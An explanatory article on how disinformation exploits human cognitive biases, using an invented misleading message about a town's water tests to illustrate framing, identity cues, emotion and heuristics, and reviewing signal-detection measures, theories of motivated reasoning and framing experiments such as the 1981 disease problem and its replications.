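# How disinformation exploits cognitive biases: framing, identity cues, emotion and mental shortcuts

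## What disinformation is and how its effect on judgement is measured

Disinformation is false or misleading content that someone spreads to deceive others. Forged documents and invented news stories are the clearest examples, but a true statement can also deceive if the sender leaves out enough of its context. States, political campaigns, companies and swindlers have all used disinformation. It interests psychologists because much of it appears to rely on ordinary habits of judgement, such as trusting one's own group or assuming that a widely held belief is sound.

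The message below is invented, as are the town and its water company.

> Hillside parents, 1 in 20 of our water tests FAILED this spring, and the company hoped we'd never notice. A nurse at the hospital won't let her own kids drink it. 4,000 neighbours have already passed this on.

In this invented case, the first figure is accurate, but the failed tests concerned the water's colour, not its safety, and the company published the results within the week. The nurse does not exist, and the sender paid for most of the 4,000 shares.

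Research on disinformation often examines four features of messages like this one. The first is wording. "One in twenty failed" and "nineteen in twenty passed" describe the same test results. Psychologists call such logically identical descriptions equivalence frames, and a change in judgement caused by the choice between them is a framing effect. The message is also an emphasis frame, because it leaves out what the tests measured. Emphasis frames stress some considerations over others, so the information may differ from one frame to another. The second feature is identity cues, which are signals that tie a message to the reader's group or to a rival one. Here, "Hillside parents", "our" and "we" point to the reader's group, and the company is the rival. The third is emotional wording, which here includes the capitals, the hint of a cover-up and the mention of children. Researchers distinguish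 this from induced emotion, which is what a reader actually feels, such as a parent's fear. The fourth is cues that a busy reader can use as shortcuts. The nurse is a source cue, which is information about who is speaking, and the share count suggests how many people agree.

### Shortcuts and biases

A heuristic is a mental shortcut that replaces a hard judgement with an easier one. Few parents can test tap water in the kitchen, for example, so they answer an easier question, such as whether someone who ought to know avoids drinking it. In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described heuristics as "highly economical and usually effective" but also as a source of systematic, predictable errors. They compared using them to judging distance by eye. Nearby things generally look sharper than distant ones, so sharpness is a fair guide, but on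 a very clear day people who rely on it underestimate how far away things are. A cognitive bias is an error that, like this one, tends in a particular direction rather than occurring at random.

A shortcut can fail by accident, as with clear air, or because somebody exploits it, as the sender of the Hillside message does. In *Information and Misinformation*, an encyclopedia entry on how people process information, Perfors (2025) defends several of these shortcuts. Members of one's own group tend to share one's values and have less motive to deceive. A claim that several people have come to accept independently is more likely to be true, other things being equal. This argument depends on their independence. If one person manufactures the agreement with a few hundred automated accounts, the number of accounts that agree is no longer evidence about the water, even though the reader is applying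 the same rule that worked last week.

Readers cannot easily stop using mental shortcuts. As Perfors notes, false hypotheses far outnumber true ones, and most patterns of evidence fit several hypotheses, which gives a liar an advantage over anyone who cannot check the facts directly.

### Intent, and the word "misinformation"

Misinformation covers false or misleading content whatever the intent behind it, so all disinformation is also misinformation. The European Commission, however, reserves "misinformation" for content that people share without harmful intent. In *Structured expert elicitation on disinformation, misinformation, and malign influence*, Kruger, Saletta and colleagues (2024) asked 42 experts, about half of them academics, about similar intent-based definitions and found broad agreement, though stronger for "disinformation" than for "misinformation". In *A survey of expert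 views on misinformation* (2023), 150 academic specialists agreed that misinformation is false and misleading information but disagreed about how much intent matters.

One difficulty is that the same claim can change category as it spreads. The experts whom Kruger and colleagues consulted observed that disinformation may become misinformation, or the reverse. For example, the Hillside sender lies, and then an anxious aunt forwards the lie in good faith. Intent is also hard to prove. *Defining Disinformation across EU and VLOP Policies* (2024), from EDMO, the European network of fact-checkers and researchers, warns that telling intentional from inadvertent deception may be impossible in many cases. In *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement for the American Psychological Association, van der Linden, Albarracín and colleagues (2025)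 add that motive is hard to establish without legal or historical documents, and they define misinformation without reference to it.

Their definition also includes content that is misleading without being false. In early 2021 the *Chicago Tribune* ran a headline saying that a healthy doctor had died two weeks after a COVID-19 vaccination and that a federal agency was investigating. Both statements were accurate, but the headline implied that the vaccine had caused the death, and no evidence at the time showed that it had.

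Participants in an experiment see the text of a false claim but not the motive behind it, so most experiments are about misinformation in general. Their results are relevant to disinformation to the extent that the test materials resemble what deceivers send out.

### Believing, sharing, changing an attitude, acting

A Hillside parent might believe the message, forward it, come to think worse of the company, or start buying bottled water, and any of these can happen without the others. People forward stories they doubt, for amusement or social reward. They can also accept a claim as true without changing their behaviour.

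van der Linden and colleagues keep these outcomes apart when they sum up the research on health, and the effects shrink along the way. Misinformation typically has very large effects on belief, considerably smaller ones on attitudes, and small ones on average on what people say they intend to do. Evidence on behaviour itself is thinner, though it exists: they cite a quasi-experiment in Italy in which media coverage of the false link between autism and the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine reduced childhood immunisation. Part of this ordering may come from the way researchers measure. The easiest place to find an effect is in a question about the very claim that a person read a minute earlier.

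Murphy, de Saint Laurent and colleagues (2023), in *What do we study when we study misinformation?*, reviewed 759 experimental studies from 2016 to mid-2022 that showed people misinformation. Of these, 78% measured belief, 18% attitudes and 18% willingness to share. About 11% asked about offline intentions, such as planning to get vaccinated. Under 2% recorded any behaviour, and all of it was online except in one study, which timed how fast people tapped keys in a laboratory. None observed whether people got vaccinated or voted. Fewer than 7% reported any delay between showing the claim and measuring the response. Many of the papers gave harmful behaviour as their reason for studying misinformation, but Murphy and colleagues advise against drawing conclusions about behaviour from studies that measured only belief, attitudes or willingness to share.

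### The headline-rating task

Researchers usually measure belief with a headline-rating task, in which participants read short claims, some true and some false, and judge each one. In *Truth Sensitivity and Partisan Bias in Responses to Misinformation*, Gawronski, Ng and Luke used a version of this task with 373 Americans, 189 Democrats and 184 Republicans. They took 60 headlines from the internet. Thirty favoured Democrats and 30 favoured Republicans, and half of each set were true. A pilot study confirmed the slant. Half of the participants said whether each headline was true or false, and the other half said whether they would consider sharing it online.

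A headline is congenial if it favours the reader's group or view. One that is congenial to one party is uncongenial to the other, so every headline serves as both. Because the parties were nearly equal in number, a gap between congenial and uncongenial claims is unlikely to come from one set of headlines being more plausible. The researchers also removed the names of the outlets. Many earlier studies had shown true headlines with a mainstream source and false ones with a dubious source, so participants could do well by judging the outlet and ignoring the claim.

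The task can also be used on topics outside party politics. Puebla, Ferrer-Urbina and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive load and individual differences as drivers of health-related misinformation*, gave 634 people at universities in Chile 32 COVID-19 headlines that Chilean fact-checkers had checked. Schemer, Tulin and Hameleers (2026), in *Biased Judgment or Lack of Skill?*, applied the same kind of analysis to claims about Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

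### Discernment and acceptance threshold

A reader who accepts 40% of the false headlines may be poor at telling true from false, or may tell them apart fairly well but be quick to answer "true". Signal detection theory separates these two possibilities. It sorts each answer into one of four categories, according to whether the headline is true and whether the reader judged it true.

| | Reader answers "true" | Reader answers "false" |
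|---|---|---|
| The claim is true | hit | miss |
| The claim is false | false alarm | correct rejection |

Let H be the share of true claims that the reader accepts and F the share of false claims that the reader accepts. Discernment (d') and the acceptance threshold (c) are then:

d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F))/2

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A proportion of 0.5 becomes 0, 0.8 becomes about 0.84, and 0.2 becomes about −0.84.

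The formulas come from a simple model of how a reader judges claims. Each claim strikes the reader as more or less convincing, and this impression varies along a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The curve for true claims sits a distance d' above the curve for false ones, with zero halfway between the two peaks. The reader answers "true" whenever the impression exceeds a cut-off, c. The share of true claims above the cut-off, H, then satisfies z(H) = d'/2 − c, and the share of false claims above it, F, satisfies z(F) = −d'/2 − c. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives d', and adding them and dividing by −2 gives c. A d' of zero means that the reader cannot tell true claims from false ones. A c of zero means no lean, a positive c means a lean towards "false", and a negative c means a lean towards "true".

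For example, a reader might accept 80% of true claims and 40% of false ones when the claims are congenial, but 60% of true claims and 20% of false ones when they are uncongenial.

| Claims | H | F | z(H) | z(F) | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congenial | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.842 | −0.253 | 1.095 | −0.294 |
| Uncongenial | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.253 | −0.842 | 1.095 | +0.294 |

Discernment is about 1.10 both for congenial claims, which favour the reader's side, and for uncongenial ones, which go against it. The threshold is −0.29 for congenial claims and +0.29 for uncongenial ones, so a congenial claim needs to seem less convincing to be accepted. As a result, the reader accepts twice as many false claims when they are congenial and rejects twice as many true claims when they are uncongenial. The difference of 0.59 between the thresholds measures partisan bias, which means accepting congenial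 claims more readily than uncongenial ones, whatever the cause. It does not show whether the bias comes from loyalty or from honest differences in what people already know, and theories of the bias disagree on this.

Simpler ways of scoring the same answers lose information. Pooling the two piles hides the reader's bias, because the reader then accepts 70% of true claims and 30% of false ones, with a threshold of zero. Counting only the false claims that the reader believed cannot separate skill from leniency. For example, a training course that moved the reader from the first row of the table to the second would halve belief in false claims without changing discernment. Yet Murphy and colleagues found that only 45% of the studies showed people both true and false information, and fewer than 7% reported discernment.

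Researchers have disagreed about how to measure partisan bias. Some earlier work looked for it in discernment, expecting biased readers to be worse at telling true claims from false ones when the claims suit their side. By that test the reader in the table is unbiased. Gawronski and colleagues argue that bias should be measured in the threshold, and the example supports them, because a person who applies different standards of proof depending on which side a claim helps is biased in the ordinary sense.

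Real data show a similar pattern. *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?* (Hubeny, Nahon and colleagues, 2025) found an average gap of 0.66 between the two thresholds among 274 American partisans who judged 80 headlines. *Understanding belief in political statements using a model-driven experimental approach* had participants judge statements by politicians, and found that political fit had an effect of about 0.66 on overall belief and only about 0.08 on discernment.

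The same scores can be calculated for sharing by counting "would share" answers instead of "true" ones. When Gawronski and colleagues compared the two halves of their sample, discernment was far lower for sharing than for judging truth, and whether a headline was true made little difference to whether people would share it. Partisan bias was large in both tasks and, contrary to their prediction, did not differ significantly between them (p = 0.40). In *Nudging Social Media toward Accuracy*, Pennycook and Rand (2022) attribute much of the disconnect between belief and sharing to people not thinking about accuracy when they decide what to share.

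### What the scores depend on

Some scoring choices affect the results. The z of 0 or 1 is infinite, so a reader who accepts every true headline would have no finite score. The standard correction replaces 0 with 1/(2N) and 1 with 1 − 1/(2N), where N is the number of headlines of that kind. With 20 true headlines, accepting all of them gives a rate of 0.975. Studies that use a rating scale must also decide which ratings count as acceptance. *Specific media literacy tips improve AI-generated visual misinformation discernment* counted ratings from six to ten.

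Other studies skip d' and subtract the average rating of false items from the average rating of true ones. *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, a meta-analysis, used this method because it had to work from mean ratings, and its main findings held under d' and c wherever the raw data were available. Still, two readers can have the same difference score but different d' values. A reader who accepts 95% of true claims and 55% of false ones and another who accepts 70% and 30% both have a difference of 40 points, but their d' values are about 1.52 and 1.05.

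Discernment scores also depend partly on the headlines. The same person will score high on a set with absurd falsehoods and low on a set with subtle ones, so comparing studies is risky unless they use the same materials. A stripped-down display, such as the plain black text Hubeny and colleagues used, makes for a clean test but removes the share counts and familiar names that a deceptive message may depend on.

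Finally, the task requires every item to be either true or false. As a headline, the Hillside message would read "One in twenty Hillside water tests failed this spring", and even a participant who was not misled would have to mark it true.

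## Theories of why people accept misleading claims

Four Hillside parents could each believe the invented message about the water tests for a different reason. One reads it while cooking and never asks what the tests measured. Another has joined a campaign against the water company and would rather not take its side. A third is frightened and takes the fear as a sign that something is wrong. The fourth has caught the company lying before, so another lie seems likely.

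Researchers have built a theory on each of these reasons. All four theories could be partly right, but they make different predictions about what happens when people know more or think harder, so experiments can distinguish between them.

### Too little thought

People who believe false news have mostly failed to stop and think about it, according to Pennycook and Rand's review *The Psychology of Fake News* (2021). The review draws on dual-process theories, which divide thinking into quick, automatic intuition and slower deliberation that may not follow. The Cognitive Reflection Test, which measures how readily people check their first answer, includes a puzzle that shows the difference. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. How much is the ball? Most people first think of 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The answer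 is 5 cents.

Readers also form a quick first impression of whether a headline is true, and familiarity, the source and "likes" can all push that impression towards "true". Seeing a false headline just once raises belief in it later, even when it is extremely implausible or goes against the reader's politics. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect. When researchers attributed a false claim to Donald Trump, his supporters believed it more and Democrats believed it less. "Likes" also increase belief. Readers who stop at the first impression accept the claim, while those who think further compare it with what they already know and may reject it. People can therefore be misled because they don't stop to think or because they know too little to check the claim.

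Pennycook and Rand give a similar explanation of sharing. In one experiment, asking some participants to rate each headline's accuracy just before deciding whether to share it cut their sharing of false headlines by 51%. The review attributes this 51% to inattention. Of the false headlines that people would otherwise have shared, participants believed another 33% and shared the remaining 16% despite knowing they were false. The figure for inattention may be too high, since some people might have been embarrassed to share a headline they had just marked as false.

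If this account is right, more thought should reduce belief in false claims whichever side they favour. Evidence that people who think harder become more willing to believe falsehoods that suit their politics would count against it. Pennycook and Rand report evidence for it from 14 American studies, in which participants who scored higher on the Cognitive Reflection Test were better at telling true headlines from false ones. This difference was about twice as large as the difference between headlines that suited participants' politics and headlines that didn't. Participants were also slightly better at telling true from false when the headlines suited their politics, so Pennycook and Rand conclude that political loyalty is not the main reason people fail to tell true news from false.

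That conclusion depends on treating the failure as one of discernment, the ability to tell truth from falsehood. Pennycook and Rand accept that people more readily believe news that fits their views, but they treat this as a separate matter. Someone spreading disinformation to a friendly audience benefits from this readiness to believe, however discerning the audience is.

They also recognise that reflection may not improve accuracy on topics such as climate change, where partisan media or political leaders have distorted what people know.

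### Identity protection

The second theory is that what people want to believe affects how they reason. Kunda (1990) distinguished two motives in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*. People who want to be accurate use the ways of thinking that seem most appropriate, while people who want a particular conclusion use those most likely to lead to it. This affects which memories come to mind and how they weigh evidence. They still need a justification that seems reasonable to them, so they cannot believe whatever they like.

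*Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025) describes how motives might steer people's reasoning. When a politician misbehaves, a supporter can compare them with other politicians, while an opponent can compare them with how politicians ought to behave. Both comparisons are defensible, so each person can make theirs without noticing that they chose it. Motives might instead change how much people think, so that they accept a welcome claim with little scrutiny and examine an unwelcome one until they find a fault.

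One person's opinion about climate change has almost no effect on the climate, but disagreeing with friends about it can damage those friendships. In *Misconceptions, Misinformation, and the Logic of Identity-Protective Cognition*, the legal scholar Dan Kahan (2017) explains that people credit or dismiss evidence to fit the beliefs that predominate in their group, so they accept misinformation more readily when it affirms their identity. He calls this identity-protective cognition. If he is right, skilled reasoners should be better at interpreting evidence to fit their group's beliefs. In the experiment that Kahan (2013) reported in *Ideology, motivated reasoning, and cognitive reflection*, the participants who scored highest on cognitive reflection were the most likely to show this bias. Pennycook and Rand would expect the opposite, and later tests have not settled the matter in Kahan's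 favour. *Bayesian or biased?*, for example, found little evidence that analytic thinking magnifies political bias.

Van Bavel and Pereira, in *The Partisan Brain* (2018), put the conflict between accuracy and loyalty into a formula for the value (V) that a person places on accurate beliefs:

V = w₁ Accuracy − Σ(w₂ Belonging + w₃ Epistemic + w₄ Existential + w₅ Status + w₆ System + w₇ Moral + … + wₙ Other goals)

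Each w is the weight a person gives to a goal in a particular situation. "Epistemic" here refers to a wish for certainty, and "system" to a wish to defend the existing order. When identity goals outweigh the accuracy goal, people adopt what their party believes, whether or not it is true. For scientists or jurors, whose group prizes accuracy, identity goals can add to the accuracy goal.

Van Bavel and Pereira apply the model to the crowd at Trump's 2017 inauguration, which the press secretary called the largest ever. Trump's supporters were more likely than Hillary Clinton's to mistake a photograph of Barack Obama's 2009 crowd for one of Trump's. According to the model, agreeing with the press secretary satisfied Republicans' wish for belonging and status. Democrats have also made errors that suit their side. For example, they were more likely than Republicans to falsely remember George W.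 Bush being on holiday during Hurricane Katrina.

The formula is hard to refute by itself because nobody can measure the weights independently of the beliefs they are supposed to explain. But it does imply that partisan bias should shrink when people care more about accuracy, so a finding that rewards for accuracy made no difference would count against it. Van Bavel and Pereira cite studies in which paying people for correct answers or holding them accountable reduced the bias. They point out that some participants may have known the right answer but given their party's answer until it cost them money.

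In *Your Fake News, Our Facts*, Oyserman and Dawson apply the idea of identity to disinformation, which they define more broadly than usual, as content meant to produce a judgement or action whether or not it is true. Their main case is the 2016 referendum on Britain's membership of the European Union. Answering the question on its merits meant weighing uncertain evidence about trade, borders and health services. They suggest that many voters instead answered the easier question of which choice felt like something "we" would do.

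Oyserman and Dawson think a campaign can bring about this switch in stages. It first asks about something people had taken for granted, which normally implies that more than one answer is possible. Familiar images and phrases then keep the audience from feeling that anything is odd. Finally, the campaign presents one choice as what "we" do and the other as a threat to who "we" are. One advertisement for leaving the EU showed a teacup, Big Ben and a red phone box to appeal to people attached to a nostalgic idea of Britain. Another used a polar bear to appeal to environmentalists. Oyserman and Dawson looked for examples in the campaign to stay and found none.

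Oyserman and Dawson's evidence that familiarity discourages careful thought comes from experiments on other topics. In Michigan and Hong Kong, Oyserman and two colleagues gave people a puzzle like the bat-and-ball problem. Those who saw it with a pink border on Valentine's Day were more likely to give the wrong, intuitive answer than those who saw no pink border or did the task a week later. A pink border is quite different from a political advertisement, and Oyserman and Dawson acknowledge that researchers had not directly tested the effect on persuasive messages. The Leave advertisements are also not evidence of how many votes they changed.

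Proponents of this theory disagree about whether careful thought helps. Oyserman and Dawson argue that identity cues work by keeping people from reasoning systematically, so a voter who stopped to think might resist them. Kahan expects that voter to use the extra thought to defend the group's position.

### Feeling as evidence

Readers may also judge a claim by how it makes them feel, a habit that the psychologist Paul Slovic and colleagues named the affect heuristic. For instance, people who like a technology tend to rate its benefits as high and its risks as low, apparently basing both judgments on the same feeling. The Hillside message frightens a parent by mentioning children. The parent then judges how likely the water is to be unsafe by how worried they feel, so strong worry makes the danger seem real.

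Emotion might instead make people reflect less, because an angry or excited reader has less attention left for checking a claim and so acts on the first impression. If so, any strong feeling should make it harder to tell true claims from false ones. But if people treat a feeling as evidence, the effect should depend on the feeling, with fear making threats more believable and a good mood making them less so.

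Pennycook and Rand's review favours the second mechanism, though on little evidence. People who reported more emotion at the start of a task, whether positive or negative, were more likely to believe false headlines, but no more likely to believe true ones. Telling people to rely on their emotions had the same effect. That result is better evidence that emotion was the cause, because the researchers gave the instruction themselves.

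The clearest test uses an emotion unrelated to the claim. Suppose a frightening film about sharks made parents more inclined to believe the message about the water. The film contains no information about the water, so the fear itself must have made them more inclined to believe it. If unrelated emotions never had such effects, emotional messages might persuade simply because readers take their neighbours' distress as evidence that something is wrong.

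### Different knowledge and different trust

According to the last theory, people who reason well can still reach different conclusions from the same report because they start with different beliefs and trust different sources. The usual way to make this precise is Bayes' rule, which gives the probability someone should assign to a claim after receiving new evidence.

Suppose that Ana and Ben both hear a Hillside councillor say that the water company hid its test results. Beforehand, each puts the chance that this is true at 50%. Ana thinks the councillor is right 90% of the time. In other words, if the company did hide the results, there is a 90% chance that the councillor would say so, and if it did not, there is a 10% chance. Ben thinks the councillor is right only 60% of the time. The rule is:

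P(true | report) = (prior × chance of the report if true) / (prior × chance of the report if true + (1 − prior) × chance of the report if false)

For Ana and Ben this gives:

Ana: (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.45 / 0.50 = 90%

Ben: (0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.30 / 0.50 = 60%

Suppose two neighbours each think a claim is 50% likely to be true, and then a councillor says it is true. One thinks the councillor is right 60% of the time, and would rise to 60%. The other thinks the councillor has a grudge and is right only 30% of the time, and would fall to 30%. They would end up 30 points apart, although neither wanted the claim to be true or false. Druckman and McGrath (2018), in *The Evidence for Motivated Reasoning In Climate Change Preference Formation*, make the same point about messages that seem to backfire. Moving away from what a speaker says can be sensible if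 you think the speaker's interests conflict with yours.

Ana and Ben's difference in trust could come from ordinary reasoning rather than bias. Two people might read an unfamiliar newspaper and think it equally likely to be a good one, which is right 90% of the time, or a useless one, which is right half the time. If it then reports something that one of them considered 90% likely and the other 10% likely, by Bayes' rule the first reader should now put the chance that the paper is good at 62%, and the second at 26%. After a few years of this, people who follow different media could distrust each other's sources without anyone having reasoned badly.

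Some philosophers and psychologists, including Dan Sperber and Hugo Mercier, argue that humans have mental mechanisms for "epistemic vigilance", which sort reliable testimony from unreliable. People who believe nonsense or reject expert advice may then have a generally good system that is misfiring. Simion (2024), in *Disinformation, Politically Motivated Reasoning, and Knowledge Resistance*, doubts that these mechanisms exist, because studies find that people detect lies barely better than chance. People do better when they know something about the speaker's situation, but Simion replies that such knowledge is ordinary evidence and requires no special mechanism. A defender of vigilance could answer that vigilance consists of weighing what one knows about a speaker.

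Simion also thinks that irrational resistance to evidence is rare, and distinguishes it from justified rejection. Someone surrounded by misleading information may have good reason to reject a true report. Someone who believes without good reason that all vaccines are unsafe can consistently conclude that the COVID-19 vaccine is unsafe, but Simion does not consider that conclusion justified. Bayes' rule alone does not distinguish these cases, since it takes the starting beliefs as given. If most rejection is justified, it makes more sense to improve the information people encounter than to correct how they think.

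This account would fail if partisans still disagreed after researchers had equalised both what they believed beforehand and whom they trusted.

### Telling motive from prior belief

Ana and Ben show why partisan disagreement alone cannot prove motivated reasoning. Democrats and Republicans may set different thresholds for believing the same headline because they want different things to be true, or because they have learned different things and trust different people. These explanations are hard to tell apart because partisans usually already believe what they want to be true. Researchers call this problem observational equivalence.

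Even experiments with random assignment can fail to separate political motivation from other reasons for accepting or rejecting a claim. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, criticise two common designs. In one, researchers describe the same study to everyone but vary the reported result. A person who already believes that gun control reduces crime has some reason to suspect the methods of a study that found the opposite, even without a political motive. In the other, researchers attribute the same policy to different parties. The party's name can stir up loyalty, but it also provides information about what the policy is likely to contain.

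Druckman and McGrath found the same ambiguity in research on climate change. In one experiment, a message about the scientific consensus increased belief in human-caused climate change among Democrats and less knowledgeable Republicans, but not among knowledgeable Republicans. Perhaps they were better at arguing the evidence away, or had come to trust climate scientists less.

To separate the explanations, Thaler (2020), in *The Fake News Effect*, devised an experiment in which prior beliefs make no difference. About 1,000 Americans answered factual questions on topics such as crime and climate change with a number that they thought was equally likely to be too high or too low. A message then told them either that the true answer was higher or that it was lower, and they had to judge whether it came from a source that is always right or one that is always wrong. Since they considered both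 answers equally likely, the message gave them no evidence about the source. Even so, they thought that messages favouring their party were 9 percentage points more likely to come from the truthful source. The effect appeared on eight of nine political topics, and Thaler replicated the main findings with new participants a year later.

So differences in knowledge and trust cannot be the whole explanation. But everyday news is not built around the exact midpoint of a reader's beliefs, so it is hard to say how much motive matters elsewhere. Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, used more realistic material, American ballot propositions. The order in which a Bayesian receives information should not affect the final belief, so they tested whether order mattered. If loyalty distorts how people read arguments, hearing which party supports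 a proposition should matter more before the arguments than after them. They found no such difference, although an endorsement from a participant's own party moved voting intentions more than twice as much as an argument in favour did.

In a second experiment, Little and Nunnari assigned participants to argue for or against a proposition. When participants learned their side only after reading the information, those arguing in favour were about 7% more likely to say they would vote for it than those arguing against. The difference was nearly 12% when they knew their side from the start. Motive may therefore affect people's judgement more when they are arguing than when they are reading quietly, so a comment thread could be a worse place to judge a claim than a news page.

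Clear evidence can also outweigh motive. Onishi (2026), in *Little Room for Motivated Reasoning?*, studied Partygate, the British scandal over gatherings in government buildings during COVID-19 restrictions. After a video came out unexpectedly during a national survey, even the governing party's supporters rated the government's performance lower. This is consistent with Kunda's limit on motivated reasoning, because a video is hard to explain away with a reasonable-sounding excuse. It is equally consistent with Bayesian updating by people who found the video convincing.

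Hutmacher and colleagues identify three open questions about motivated reasoning: what triggers it, which mental processes produce it, and how to recognise it in a given judgement. The second is awkward because people sometimes avoid unwelcome information and sometimes seek it out to rebut it, so researchers can read either behaviour as a sign of motive. On the third, Hutmacher and colleagues describe an experiment that measured people's prior beliefs and wishes separately and found that both contributed to bias. The separation is imperfect, since people may hold a belief because they want it to be true. Randomly assigning people to teams avoids some of this difficulty, because the teams then don't differ in their histories.

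Experiments also cannot settle what counts as unbiased reasoning. On one view, it is rational to examine an argument more strictly when it contradicts what you have good reason to believe. On another, people should judge the quality of evidence regardless of whether they like its conclusion. Hutmacher and colleagues ask researchers to state which standard they are using.

### What each account predicts

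Experiments can still distinguish between the theories by changing one condition at a time. Tappin and Mckay (2026), in *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information*, found that giving people information about a policy weakened the influence of party cues, while effortful thinking by itself did not. The table covers these two changes and emotion. Some entries are inferences, because not every theorist has addressed every case.

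| Account | Readers have the same knowledge and trust the same sources | Readers think for longer | Readers feel an emotion unrelated to the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too little thought | The partisan gap shrinks, but people who do not stop to think still accept false claims | Belief in false claims falls, whichever side they favour | Belief in false claims rises only if the emotion cuts thinking short |
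| Identity protection | The partisan gap remains | The gap stays or widens for Kahan, but may narrow for Oyserman and Dawson | Little changes unless the emotion makes the group feel threatened |
| Feeling as evidence | Readers who feel differently about a claim still judge it differently | The effect of the feeling weakens | Belief changes, although the evidence is the same |
| Different knowledge and trust | The partisan gap disappears | Little changes unless thinking brings relevant knowledge to mind | Nothing changes |

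## Experiments on framing

Wording is the easiest feature of a misleading message to study separately, because an experimenter can change a few words without changing the facts. The best-known experiment of this kind is about an imaginary epidemic.

### The disease problem

Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked students at Stanford University and the University of British Columbia to imagine that the United States was preparing for an unusual disease expected to kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes for fighting it. A group of 152 read that under one programme "200 people will be saved", while the other offered a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the certain option and 28% the gamble.

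Another 155 students read the same story with the programmes described in terms of deaths. Under one programme, "400 people will die". The other offered a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that 600 would. This time 22% chose the certain option and 78% chose the gamble.

The two groups faced the same choice, since 400 people die if 200 of the 600 survive, and both gambles had the same odds and results. Yet the share choosing the certain option differed by 50 percentage points.

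Each programme saves 200 lives on average, so choosing between certainty and a gamble is a matter of taste, and neither choice is an error. But the two groups of students, who should have been much alike, chose in opposite ways when the programmes were described differently. No single student was inconsistent, since each saw only one version. Tversky and Kahneman report the same reversal among university faculty and physicians.

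### Deriving the reversal

They explain the result with prospect theory, which they had developed to describe how people choose between risky options. According to the theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, which the wording of the disease problem can move. The word "saved" encourages readers to start from 600 deaths and see each survivor as a gain, while "die" encourages them to start from no deaths and see each death as a loss.

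People also become less sensitive as amounts grow. Gaining $20 instead of $10 feels like a bigger improvement than gaining $120 instead of $110, and the same holds for losses. In 1992 Tversky and Kahneman published estimates, based on choices about money, that turn this idea into a formula for the value v of an outcome x:

v(x) = x^0.88 for gains

v(x) = −2.25 × |x|^0.88 for losses

Applying the formula to lives is only an illustration, but it produces the reversal. The table multiplies the value of each outcome by its stated probability. An outcome of zero has a value of zero, so it adds nothing.

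| Description | Certain option | Gamble | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | 200^0.88 = 105.9 | 1/3 × 600^0.88 = 92.8 | Certain option |
| Deaths | −2.25 × 400^0.88 = −2.25 × 194.9 | −2.25 × 2/3 × 600^0.88 = −2.25 × 185.6 | Gamble |

The certain option is worth more when the description is about lives saved (105.9 against 92.8), but it is the larger loss when the description is about deaths (194.9 against 185.6).

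The 2.25 makes losses weigh more heavily than gains, a tendency called loss aversion. In this calculation, the reversal comes from the exponent of 0.88. Popular accounts often credit loss aversion, but it has no influence on the choice here because it multiplies both options equally. If the exponent were 1, the options would tie at 200 in one version and at 400 in the other. Because it is below 1, saving 600 people feels less than three times as good as saving 200, which makes the gamble less attractive. For the same reason, 600 deaths feel less than one and a half times as bad as 400, which makes the gamble more attractive.

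The calculation uses the stated probabilities, but Tversky and Kahneman also proposed that people give moderate and high probabilities too little weight. That would make the gamble less attractive in the first version and less frightening in the second, which would widen both gaps.

### Replications

The effect is real, but most later studies have found a smaller one. *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (Klein, Ratliff and colleagues, 2014) describes the Many Labs project, which in 2013 retested the disease problem and 12 other effects on 6,344 people in 36 groups, 25 in the United States and 11 in other countries. The researchers left out the word "Asian", which the 1981 problem had used for the disease, and named the country where each group was.

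FORRT's catalogue of replications lists the result under the title of the original essay, *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*. Many Labs found an effect of d = 0.60. This d, which is unrelated to the d' that measures discernment, is the gap between two groups in standard deviations. Researchers usually call 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The 1981 percentages convert to a d of about 1.15, so the replications found about half the original effect. A d of 0.60 is a gap of about 29 percentage points, compared with 50 in the original.

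Gaines (2025), in *Life-or-Death Framing of Public-Health Policy in a Pandemic*, describes the Many Labs estimate as 53% to 67% of the original effect size. Those figures probably come from the confidence interval for d itself, 0.53 to 0.67, centred on 0.60. If so, the range is closer to 46% to 58% of the original.

FORRT lists four replications of the 1981 essay, all recorded as successful, but only two concern the disease problem. A third is about how much people value information. The fourth tested a shopping problem from the same essay with 7,228 people. For a discount on a cheap item, 49% would go to another branch of the shop, compared with 32% for a discount on an expensive one.

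Gaines tested whether the effect would hold among people who had thought hard about such choices. In September and October 2020, 1,000 Americans in a large election survey imagined being in charge of their state's pandemic policy. In the scenario, lifting all restrictions would cause 600 deaths a week, and they chose between two ways of loosening the rules more gradually. The options had the same odds as in the 1981 experiment. The certain option was only about 5 percentage points more popular when described in terms of lives saved rather than deaths, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.23).

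A third group saw both descriptions together and was the most likely of all the groups to choose the certain option.

Two findings suggest that real stakes do not make people immune to wording. First, Gaines compared the result with 11 other estimates from 2020, and most were at least as large as the Many Labs effect, though none matched the original. It made little difference whether the question mentioned COVID-19 or an unnamed disease. Second, within the survey, wording seemed to affect people more if they knew someone who had died. The gap was about 20 points among these 134 people and 6 among the rest. The groups were small, though, and the 20-point gap was not statistically significant either (p ≈ 0.13).

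The wording of the question may also have affected the answers. In the version about lives saved, Gaines had written that the certain option would save 200 "of those 600 people", which accidentally made it easier to see that the options were equal on average. But the answers that differed most from those of 1981 came from the version about deaths, which lacked this wording.

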